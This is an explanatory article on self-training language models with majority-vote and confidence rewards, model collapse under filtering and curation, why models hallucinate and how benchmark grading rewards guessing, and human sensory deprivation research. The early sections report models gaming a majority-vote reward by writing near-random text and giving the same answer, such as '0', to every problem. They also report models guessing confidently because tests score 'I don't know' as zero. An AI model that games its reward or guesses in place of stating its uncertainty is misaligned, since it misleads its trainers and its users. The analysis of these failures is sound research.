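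*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) turned this vote into a reward. The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the majority earned one point, whether or not it was correct. On new competition problems, the model's accuracy roughly doubled, and with two of the three training sets it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on correct answers.

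On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is ideal for earning the reward, because identical answers always agree.

He and colleagues proved that this kind of reward tends to strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. If the majority answer has probability $p$, and training fully optimises the reward before the next vote, its new probability is

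$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the previous model. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. Real training moves in smaller steps, but the direction is the same. The formula contains nothing about whether the majority answer is right.

He and colleagues also tried rewarding confidence directly. All five rewards they compared eventually failed, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the total probability. Rewarding low uncertainty at each token led to repetition. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate test, they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. Its preferred answer switched from right to wrong, or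 from wrong to right, in only three cases.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of majority-vote training failing completely. After 846 steps of training on science questions, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave "0" as its final answer. It also answered "0" to a question about a spinning wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned full reward because all the model's other attempts had also ended in "0".

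Developers can delay or avoid this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues preserved peak performance by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. Training was also more stable when they used fixed majority answers from the original model, or only the easiest third of the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared answers with the majority answer to a reworded version of the same question, which kept voting accuracy stable in three models where ordinary voting collapsed. But a model that answered "0" to every question would still get full reward, so rewording makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove the incentive to use it.

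Training on wrong majority answers can also do less harm than the formula for a single problem suggests. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how each answer would change a model's weights. One training step combines the effects of many problems, and wrong labels largely cancel out if they push the weights in unrelated directions. When the researchers made 20% of the labels wrong at random, the average update still pointed in the right direction. When they chose the same share of wrong labels by answer length, the update's agreement with the correct direction fell to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, and at 31% wrong it was negative.

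Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones in the experiments, which covered only about the first 20 training steps. This is compatible with the later collapse. Answering "0" to every problem is an error shared across problems, so it would not cancel out as random errors would.

Training on true answers still produced a better model than training on majority votes. On a standard mathematics test, the majority of 64 answers was right for 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true answers. The accuracy of single answers rose by 24 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26 with true answers. Majority-vote training therefore mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by a vote.

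### What a perfect checker can still lose

A checker can only select answers that the model has produced. Suppose a problem set contains 90 easy problems, which the model solves 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which it solves 1% of the time. If it tries each problem ten times and a perfect checker keeps every correct answer, the new training set will contain about 810 solutions to easy problems and one to a hard problem. Hard problems then fall from 10% of the problem set to about 0.1% of the training data, and there is a 37% chance that they disappear entirely.

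Reinforcement learning has a similar limit because it usually compares a model's answers to the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. This happened for 92 of 256 problems in one batch from Wilson and colleagues, even though the reward used the true answers. STaR partly solves this for problems with known answers by giving the model the answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it. This adds outside information, but the reasoning may be plausible without being valid.

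Selection can also remove rare cases directly. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, studied checkers that compare synthetic examples with a narrow set of real ones. For example, a hospital that uses its own patients' records to judge whether synthetic records are realistic might reject accurate records of diseases it rarely sees.

In one mathematical model, repeatedly keeping only the generated samples closest to a target provably causes collapse, in the sense of vanishing variance, even if the developer keeps all the original data and every later batch. Each round fits a bell curve to the accumulated data, generates new samples and adds the ones closest to the target. Suppose the target is exactly the true average and the checker keeps the closest half. That half has only about 14% of the variance of the full batch. If the samples kept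 in each round are as numerous as the original dataset, the variance of all the accumulated data falls to about 8% of its original value after 20 rounds and 2% after 100.

According to a formula that Qiao and colleagues quote, a pool that grows by 200 unselected samples per round keeps about 99% of its variance on average, however many rounds follow. Filtering for typical examples can therefore do more damage than not filtering at all. Qiao and colleagues propose that several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw data. This reduced the loss of variety in their experiments, but the reference can only represent cases that at least one institution has seen.

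### What people choose to keep

People also filter synthetic data, often without meaning to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The dataset JourneyDB contains only the chosen pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this as a choice among $K$ samples, in which a person picks sample $x_k$ with probability

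$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is a score for how much the person likes sample $x$. If each new model trains only on the chosen samples, the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises to the maximum and its variance shrinks to zero, so in the long run only the most preferred kinds of output remain.

Even a mild preference has this effect. Suppose half of a model's images show mountains and half show beaches, and users choose between two images at a time. They pick a mountain over a beach two times out of three, and choose at random when both images show the same thing. Mountains then make up 58% of the next training set, 66% of the one after that and about 98% after ten rounds.

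Ferbach and colleagues tested this on a generator of small photographs in ten categories, using a classifier in place of human curators. When the classifier was set to favour images of aeroplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. They then favoured any image that the classifier recognised with confidence, regardless of category. The categories' shares still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others.

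With a training mixture of two thirds real and one third selected images, the shares stayed roughly equal while the average score improved. However, the mathematical guarantee is more limited, and for choices among four images it applies only if less than a quarter of the training data is synthetic. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that someone who deliberately manipulates the choices can also steer the model, and that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent this.

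Whether curation improves a model depends on whose preferences it reflects and what the model is for. Users may want attractive pictures more than a representative sample of the world. But preference is a poor check on accuracy, and the people who select the data may be similar to one another. Ferbach and colleagues cite a warning in the documentation of one image-rating dataset that its raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies.

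### Keeping what surprises the model

Most of these methods favour outputs that the checker, the curators or the model already prefer. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) do nearly the opposite, selecting the documents that the current model predicts least well, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. They score each document by the model's perplexity on it, which they call surplexity. Llama 2 gave one Wikipedia passage a score of 1.6 and one scientific abstract a score of 44.5, so the method would choose the abstract.

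The researchers tested this on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Wikipedia articles, BBC news and scientific abstracts. In each of ten rounds, the model received the first 64 tokens of human-written documents and continued them. It then trained on 1,000 documents, which they selected in different ways.

The researchers measured the variety of words in the model's output and its accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, as well as how unevenly it spread probability over possible next tokens and how often it gave a single token more than 99% of the probability. When Llama 2 trained only on model-written text from all three sources, its variety score fell by about 7.5% and its accuracy by about 23%. By the tenth round, it was repeating one sentence over and over.

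Choosing the most surprising documents prevented this decline. Variety was about the same as with randomly chosen human documents, and accuracy was slightly higher. The surprise filter also gave the most even token probabilities and the fewest near-certain predictions. This is partly expected, because training a model on text to which it assigns low probability makes its predictions less concentrated.

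Nearly all the selected documents were human-written, so the filter largely served to find human text without a detector. Its selections also changed with what the model had just learned. After a round with many news articles, news became less surprising, and the next selection contained more scientific abstracts.

Gambetta and colleagues connect their method to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes perception and learning as ways to minimise surprise over time. A system can reduce surprise by learning to predict the world better, or by receiving only input it already expects. A model that trains on its own text does the second, so its expectations grow stronger without being tested against the world. The surprise filter is meant to restore that test. The experiments support the filter but do not test Friston's principle.

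The main objection is that surprising text may be wrong. A false date, a garbled sentence or a string of random characters can have a higher perplexity than a true statement. Surprise was a useful sign of new information in this experiment because the human documents came from fairly reliable sources. On the open web, the same rule could select spam and errors. Gambetta and colleagues cite research showing that infants prefer things that are neither too predictable nor too random, which suggests that the filter may also need an upper limit on perplexity.

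Gambetta and colleagues favored surprising text because they wanted to preserve variety over ten rounds of training, and their mixture included reliable human text. Feng and colleagues improved their news summaries by keeping the least surprising ones, but they wanted accuracy after a single round and all their candidates were machine-written. A developer who wants both accuracy and variety could use surprise to find text that might contain something new, and an outside check to decide whether it is true.

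## Why language models state falsehoods without any retraining on their own text

Repeated retraining on its own text can make a model lose facts, but most hallucinations occur without it. A language model trained only once, on error-free human text, would still state falsehoods, because that text leaves out many facts people will ask about and developers often reward models for answering anyway.

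### Facts that no pattern predicts

A model that has learned arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if it has never seen the two numbers together. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts systematic and contrast them with arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977. A model has to read that date somewhere, as it does a person's birthday.

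The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate roughly how often new text will contain facts missing from it. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. A statement picked at random then has a 20% chance of concerning someone the other 999 don't mention. A new statement from the same source has almost the same chance of concerning someone the 1,000 don't mention, so about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

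The rest of the argument depends on calibration, which pretraining encourages by training a model to predict text as it actually occurs. If 20% of real birthday statements concern people outside the training text, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to such statements. But it has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of these statements will be false. The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays it saw once, but their number gives an estimate of how many it never saw.

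Kalai and colleagues turned this into a theorem that covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. With $N$ training examples, the error rate satisfies, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err}\;\ge\; sr-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here $sr$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ is the model's miscalibration. For birthdays, $|E|=364$. If $sr$ is 20%, the model is perfectly calibrated and the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, the model's error rate must be at least 18%. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because the theorem makes a larger allowance for chance when there is less data. The researchers also proved that a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than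 $sr$. In the example with 100 million statements, a suitable training method keeps it below about 20.1%.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of recognising whether a statement is valid. The test set is half true statements and half random falsehoods, and a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. In the birthday example, nothing in its training data would lead the model to give a high probability to the right date for someone it has never seen, so it rejects about 20% of the true statements, which is 10% of the test set. Kalai and colleagues proved that the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the error rate in this test, which again gives a minimum of about 20%.

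### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and Vempala's original version assumes that each document states at most one arbitrary fact, that every statement in the training text is true, and that the documents are drawn independently from a world that doesn't change. Real training text breaks all of these assumptions. In their result, the model makes errors even when all its training text is true, and false statements in that text would normally add more.

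The original version also requires plausible falsehoods to outnumber facts enormously. Its guarantee, again with 99% probability, is

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once and $n$ is the number of documents. For birthdays, the third term is $300/364\approx0.82$, so the formula guarantees nothing when $\widehat{MF}$ is 20%. It works for facts such as who ate what for lunch, where and on which day, for which there are vastly more false combinations than true ones. The later theorem is what makes the birthday example rigorous.

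The most important assumption is that the training text gives no reason to think one unseen statement more likely than another. This fails when facts follow a pattern, as when somebody eats the same lunch every day and a model can correctly predict next Tuesday's. Kalai and Vempala accept that such patterns should reduce hallucination. They also consider a weaker assumption, under which unseen statements are equally likely to be true but some true ones may appear far more often than others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the result based on this weaker assumption guarantees nothing once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen candidates for each fact.

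The word "calibrated" in the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper can also mislead, because it means that the model's probabilities match how often statements occur in text. A model that replaced every invented birthday with "I don't know" would be miscalibrated in this sense, because real text contains birthdays in those places. Any confidence it stated could still be accurate. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that states its uncertainty accurately and rarely hallucinates, although pretraining alone is unlikely to produce one.

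Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model, concentrating probability on facts it had learned well. If the model's output later becomes training data, however, a successor would have fewer rare facts to learn from, because moving probability towards well-learned facts has much the same effect as a low sampling temperature. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs of a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

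The theorem doesn't explain every hallucination. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent titles. Models do it anyway, and in one case lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented court cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

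Other errors come from how a model processes its input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model receives text as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one, without needing new information about the world.

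### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further to make them useful and accurate, which has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess confidently because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

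A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a model is right with probability $c$ and loses $\lambda$ points for an error, the expected score for answering is

$$c-\lambda(1-c).$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is worthwhile only if $c>\lambda(1-c)$. To make the break-even point equal to a chosen confidence $t$, set

$$\lambda=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t=0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, for $t=0.75$ it is 3, and for $t=0.9$ it is 9. (The paper itself prints 2 for $t=0.75$, but its formula gives 3.)

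Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. If each correct answer earns one point and wrong answers carry no penalty, the guesser wins 70 to 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser's score falls to −20 and the other model still scores 60.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. If it is not stated, a model that answers less readily will do better on some tests and one that answers more readily will do better on others. Stating it lets a single model do best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. Some school exams similarly tell students the penalty for wrong answers.

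The researchers checked ten popular tests for language models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a graded scale that might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a falsehood. This survey shows that the tests give models an incentive to guess, but not how strongly that incentive affects training. An experiment that trained the same model under two grading schemes would be better evidence of the effect.

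Rewards can also damage calibration, as a question with two possible answers shows. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right 60% of the time, and let $q$ be the probability it gives to A. Pretraining minimises the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the right answer, which here is

$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q).$$

This is smallest at $q=0.6$, so pretraining favours the calibrated value. If later training instead gives one point whenever the model's sampled answer is right, the expected reward is

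$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q,$$

which is largest at $q=1$. The model then always answers A with a probability of 100%, while still being right only 60% of the time. Training that also scores the model's stated confidence could avoid this.

The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is a set of graphs OpenAI published in 2023 showing GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but after reinforcement learning its probabilities matched its accuracy much less closely. Kalai and Vempala interpret this as a consequence of reducing hallucination. However, the graphs cover only one model, and multiple-choice questions don't test the kind of calibration in their theorem. In the more recent ConfidenceBench comparison, some current models stated their confidence far more reliably than others, so further training doesn't harm calibration equally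 in all models.

### How much current models guess

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

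This formula leaves out correct answers, including lucky guesses. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a hallucination rate of 100%. One that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and declines to answer 45 has a rate of 50%, although it makes four and a half times as many errors. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

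Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% in November for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so Astra guesses often even though it gets many answers right. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

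The table converts the October rates into actual errors. Opus's accuracy follows from its net score of 48, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Questions answered correctly | Questions answered wrongly | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
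| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | about 4% |

Opus would give false answers to about one in six of these questions, not one in two, and would give more correct answers than either Gemini model.

Knowledge alone can't explain such differences. On an earlier version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives figures of 50% and 15% for that model in September. Of every 100 questions, the older model got about 40 wrong and the newer one about 8, though they got nearly the same number right. Both models come from Google, which suggests that a developer can greatly reduce guessing through training. Willingness to guess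 is only part of the difference, because a model also has to be able to recognise which questions it can't answer correctly.

Whether less guessing is better depends on how harmful an error is. In the same September comparison, GPT-6 Astra had 63% accuracy and a 51% hallucination rate. The table shows scores for Astra and Argon under different penalties for errors, assuming that neither model would change its answers if told the penalty.

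| Points lost for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 63 |
| 1 (the test's own rule) | 42 | 43 |
| 3 | about 27 | about 6 |

Astra is clearly ahead if wrong answers lose no points, and Argon is clearly ahead if each one loses three. Under the test's own scoring rule, the two are nearly equal. That rule makes guessing worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident, which may suit trivia better than questions about drug doses.

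The rates also depend on the questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 59% is too large to dismiss.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own earlier mistakes can also lead it to state more falsehoods, even within a single answer. Suppose a user asks whether 9,409 is prime and the model begins with "Yes" before doing any division. An explanation that fits that answer will be false, because 9,409 is 97 × 97.

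Kalai and Vempala reject the statistical argument that models hallucinate because they write one token at a time and can reach a point from which no true continuation is possible. Any distribution over whole texts can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so a perfect predictor would reach such points only as often as real text does. They accept, however, that real models might make such errors because they can do only limited computation before each token. If a model is asked whether a number is prime, for example, working through the divisions before giving a verdict would help.

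Several mechanisms could make a model repeat or extend its mistakes. Ott describes induction heads, parts of a language model that continue earlier patterns in the text by copying them. He also cites research showing that the format of examples often influences a model more than whether they are correct. A model can therefore treat a wrong answer as an example to follow if it is in the right format.

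Another account that Ott describes treats learning from context as inference about the hidden task behind the text. A hypothetical case shows why this could spread errors. Suppose 90% of the texts a model has read come from careful writers, who get 2% of answers wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 40% wrong. For a new text, the best prediction is an error rate of about 6%. After one wrong answer, the writer is probably careless, and the predicted error rate rises to

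$$\frac{0.1\times0.4\times0.4+0.9\times0.02\times0.02}{0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.02}\approx28\%.$$

After two wrong answers in a row it is 39%. A model that predicts text well should therefore assign a higher probability to a mistake when it follows other mistakes, even if the model made them itself. Later training is supposed to make the model favour correct answers instead, but the pigeonholing tests by Nam and colleagues suggest that this training doesn't remove the tendency.

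This effect, which researchers call self-conditioning, matters most in long tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and its first error raises the chance to 5% for all later steps. In a task with 100 steps it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 1%. In a task with five steps, the average rises only from 0.050 to 0.054, so a short test would hardly reveal the effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* measured accuracy at the hundredth turn, which is late enough to detect it.

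A model often has the information to recognise its own errors. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's token probabilities or from its answers to further questions. Asking these questions in a new conversation keeps the original error from influencing the answers.

### Information that arrives with the question

Retrieval can also give a model grounding input when it answers, without changing its weights. Software searches a collection of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can then give a birthday that never appeared in its training text, if the search finds it. Retrieval can help even when the collection contains only the training text and so adds no new information about the world, because it can supply facts the model failed to store. Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database for facts such as article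 titles, which appear in the training text but which the model may not have room to store.

Suppose a model gets 100 birthday questions, and 20 concern people it has never seen. A search finds the right page for 15 of them, a namesake's page for two, and nothing for three. If the model uses the page it finds and otherwise answers "I don't know", it makes two errors, compared with about 20 if it guessed without searching. If it guesses when the search finds nothing, it makes about five. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading still rewards a guess after a failed search if it gives errors and "I don't know" the same score.

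Even when given the right document, a model may add things that aren't in it. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which models invented details while summarising or translating a text, sometimes when told to use only that text. They see no statistical reason why this must happen, since anyone who can compare the output with the source can filter out the additions. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had reduced these errors more than errors about the world in general.

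A retrieved source may be wrong, or another model may have written it, as with many recent web pages. If such a page contains a model's guess, retrieval supplies the guess as if it were evidence. Agreement between several pages adds little support if they all copied from the same model.

A calculator or a program can answer a systematic question, such as a sum or the number of Ds in a word, that a search might not. But the result depends on what the model asks the tool to do. If the model enters the wrong column of figures, a calculator will add them correctly and still give the wrong total.

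Users also provide grounding input when they describe their own situation or correct an error. A patient who tells a chatbot that she is allergic to penicillin adds a fact that pretraining could not have supplied. But users can also be wrong, and Nam and colleagues found that models often followed users' mistaken answers. A prompt can also mislead a model unintentionally. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true continuation except one that rejects the premise.

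Unless the system stores a correction or a developer later trains on it, the correction affects the model's answers only while it remains in the input. The next user to ask the same question may get the original mistake.

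## What sensory deprivation does to people

Retrieved documents and users' corrections can give a language model information about the world while it works. People get such information through their senses almost every waking moment, and since the 1950s psychologists have studied what happens when most of it stops. An early article, *Sensory Deprivation*, concluded that a stable mental state depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. Later evidence supports the weaker conclusion that people with little to perceive often see or hear things that are not there, but can usually still think clearly when someone gives them a task.

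### The McGill experiments

In the best-known experiment, Bexton, Heron and Scott (1954) at McGill University in Montreal paid 22 male students to lie on a bed in a small, lit cubicle, usually for two to three days. The students wore goggles that let through light but no shapes. Gloves and long cardboard cuffs limited what they could feel, and a steady hum masked outside sounds. They still received plenty of light and noise, but with little pattern in it.

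The researchers tested the students before, during and after isolation. The students became confused and did worse at solving problems in the cubicle and just after leaving it. Many also reported hallucinations. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, one student saw giant false teeth floating down a river on a raft, and another felt pellets from a tiny rocket ship hit his arm. The hallucinations stopped as soon as the students left, but headaches and difficulty studying sometimes lasted up to 24 hours.

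*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955), by a member of the same group, gives the most detailed figures. Of 29 students in the group's earlier experiments, 18 could say when their hallucinations began. The average was 33 hours, but the times ranged from 9 to 85 hours, with a median of about 23. Four students were confident that they had seen nothing, and the other seven were unsure when their visions had occurred or whether they had been awake. The share who hallucinated while awake was therefore between 62% and 86%.

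Doane then isolated another 13 students, most of them for three to five days, and nine reported hallucinations. These usually began as patches of light or thin lines. Some students went on to see patterns like wallpaper, then objects, and occasionally whole scenes with people. The images seemed to be in front of their eyes, unlike ordinary imagination, and the students had little control over them. For example, one student tried to see a bottle of beer at the experimenter's suggestion, but saw an empty bottle, upside down.

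Two variations suggest that the loss of visual patterns mattered most. Four more students wore only the mask and were free to talk, walk about and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, and one of those two first did so during a walk outdoors. Doane also put five students who were already hallucinating into complete darkness. Their visions became more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had disappeared in three students and weakened greatly in the other two. If only the amount of stimulation mattered, removing the light should have made the hallucinations stronger.

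When the mask came off, the real world looked distorted too. Twelve of the 13 isolated students saw still scenes shimmer or drift, and 11 saw straight parallel lines as curved. Most of these distortions wore off within 20 minutes, but some lasted for hours.

### Studies that found little

Other researchers did not find this decline in thinking. Vernon and colleagues reported few ill effects in the 1950s, and *Cognitive Test Performance Under LSD-25, Placebo and Isolation* (Goldberger, 1966) reported the clearest negative result. It compared three groups of 14 unemployed actors, recruited because they had time to spare and could describe their experiences well. One group lay on beds in a lit room for eight hours, wearing translucent eyecups and hearing constant white noise. They took their tests over an intercom without getting up or removing the eyecups. The second group took LSD, and the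 third took a placebo and spent the day in a dimly lit room.

The table shows three of the results, adjusted for how well each group did under normal conditions.

| Test | Placebo | Isolation | LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words named in three minutes | 40.8 | 43.6 | 21.4 |
| Errors in counting backwards by sevens | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Errors in rhyming puzzles | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.4 |

LSD impaired performance on nearly every test, but isolation did not significantly impair it on any. The isolated group had a better average than the placebo group on every measure except the rhyming puzzles. With only 14 people per group, the study could have missed a small effect. The placebo group also spent a boring day waiting for a drug to work, which made an effect of isolation harder to detect. But the tests were sensitive enough to detect the effect of LSD, so a large effect of isolation should have shown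 up.

Earlier evidence that sensory deprivation disturbs people was weaker than it looked. Lawes, in *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, listed a 1958 study by Goldberger and a colleague among those that had found marked disturbances. The volunteers in that study had done worse on only one test, and Goldberger later discovered that its two versions were not equivalent. A 1960 study by Zubek and colleagues found that even a week of darkness and silence produced very few changes in mental performance.

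Zubek and colleagues suggested several reasons why the McGill students had nevertheless done worse. The students had diffuse light instead of darkness, their tests were longer, and they heard the questions instead of reading them. Goldberger added that repeatedly taking long tests may have reduced their motivation.

A test may also remove the impairment it is supposed to measure. Goldberger proposed that isolation weakens people's ability to start and sustain their own trains of thought, but that a task from outside quickly restores normal thinking. This would explain how people can feel unable to think and still score normally. Some volunteers arrived with problems they planned to think about but found they could not concentrate on them for long. But the only evidence for the proposal is what the volunteers said, and nobody had measured how well people concentrate during an ordinary day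 with nothing to do.

### The panic button

Volunteers might also report strange experiences because they think the experimenter wants them to. The psychiatrist Martin Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which people infer what is expected of them in a study. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969), he explains why he suspected that such cues affected sensory deprivation research. Dramatic effects tended to appear about two thirds of the way through an experiment, whether it lasted eight hours or three weeks. When Orne's group asked people only to imagine being in such an experiment, the answers closely resembled the published results.

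The McGill records fit the two-thirds pattern only loosely. According to the times in Doane's table, the 18 students first hallucinated between 11% and 93% of the way through their stay, with an average of 44%.

Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested the cues by leaving out the deprivation. Everyone spent four hours alone in a well-lit cubicle with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and optional sums. *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate* (Orne, 1966) describes how ten of them first had a medical screening and signed a form releasing the experimenters from liability. The experimenters asked them to report anything strange they saw or smelled, and showed them a red "panic button" that would bring immediate release. A tray of syringes and emergency drugs was in view. The experimenters did none of this with the control group, and told its members that they were controls for a sensory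 deprivation study.

Both groups then took tests like those earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation. The groups differed significantly, at the 1% level, in ways that earlier studies had attributed to deprivation. Neither group had lost any sensory input, so the cues must have caused the difference.

The size of that difference is harder to interpret, because the controls knew they were controls and may have tried to appear normal. No third group went into the cubicle without a cue. Orne also stressed that the result did not rule out real effects of deprivation. It showed that an experiment has to separate those effects from the effects of expectation.

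The McGill experiments did not do this. Doane told the students to report any "visual images", and the electrodes on their scalps must have made them think that something unusual might happen. Three of the experimenters tried the isolation themselves and reported far more kinds of visual disturbance than the average student did. They had stayed in longer, about six days each, but they also knew what to look for.

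Some of Doane's results are nevertheless hard to explain by expectation. Students who guessed that less input should cause more hallucinations would not have reported that their hallucinations faded in darkness. Doane also gave visual tests before and after isolation, and compared the changes with those in 13 people who had not been isolated. Four of the 21 measures changed significantly more in the isolated students, whereas chance would produce about one. For example, the isolated students judged the size of distant discs more by the size of the image on the retina, and less by the discs' true size. Few students would have known to aim for this result. But tiredness or stiffness after days in bed, which the control group did not have, may explain the changes, so the test results are only suggestive.

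Of the reported effects, impaired thinking has held up least well to the criticism, because better-controlled studies mostly failed to find it. The evidence for changes in perception is stronger, and later experimenters have tested for them without a panic button.

### Twenty-five minutes in a dark, silent room

Interest revived in 2009, when Mason and Brady reported distorted perceptions after only 15 minutes in a dark, soundproof chamber. Their study had just 19 participants, and Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) pointed out that the researchers gave them a panic button.

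Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, replaced the button with a microphone and doubled the number of people. From 317 volunteers who had filled in a questionnaire, they chose 18 prone to hallucinations in everyday life and 18 who were not. Each person spent 25 minutes in the chamber and 25 minutes alone in an ordinary office. Half started in the chamber and half in the office. Participants rated 48 unusual experiences from 0 to 3 at home some weeks beforehand and again after each session, so the highest possible total was 144.

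| Average score | At home | Office | Chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiences, prone group | 37.0 | 36.8 | 49.3 |
| All experiences, other group | 13.8 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
| Perceptual distortions, prone group | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Perceptual distortions, other group | 1.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

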